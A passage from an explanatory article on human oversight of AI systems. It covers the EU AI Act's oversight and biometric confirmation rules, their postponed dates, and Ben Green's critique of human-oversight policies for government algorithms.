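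A third group thinks supervision will become unnecessary as training aligns AI systems with what people want. Mitchell and colleagues reply that this depends on advances nobody has yet demonstrated, and that training on human preferences can't replace supervision if tired or inattentive people supply the preferences. Their reply is weaker against training on verified outcomes, although someone still has to decide which outcomes to verify.

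### Oversight in law

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system too much. Wu and colleagues' survey gives some reason to doubt that this awareness will change what people do.

When a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data, such as their face, the Act generally requires two people to confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it. Two inattentive reviewers can still miss most errors. If each caught 13.6 per cent of errors, independently of the other, together they would catch about 25 per cent.

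The EU has postponed these requirements, which were to apply to many high-risk systems from August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An assistant that only drafts a letting agent's email would probably not count as high-risk.

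In 2022 Ben Green, who studies the public use of algorithms, reviewed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them. He also argued that such policies can legitimise flawed systems. An agency that adopts an unreliable risk score can defend it by pointing to the official who approves each result. When the score harms someone, the official takes the blame for an error she had little chance of catching.

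Agencies need not remove the official, who may still catch an obvious mistake. Green proposes that an agency should first have to justify using the algorithm at all and produce evidence that its form of oversight works, and that the public should be able to review both before the system goes into use. That standard would require the provider of Ruth's assistant to show how many bad letters people like her stop.
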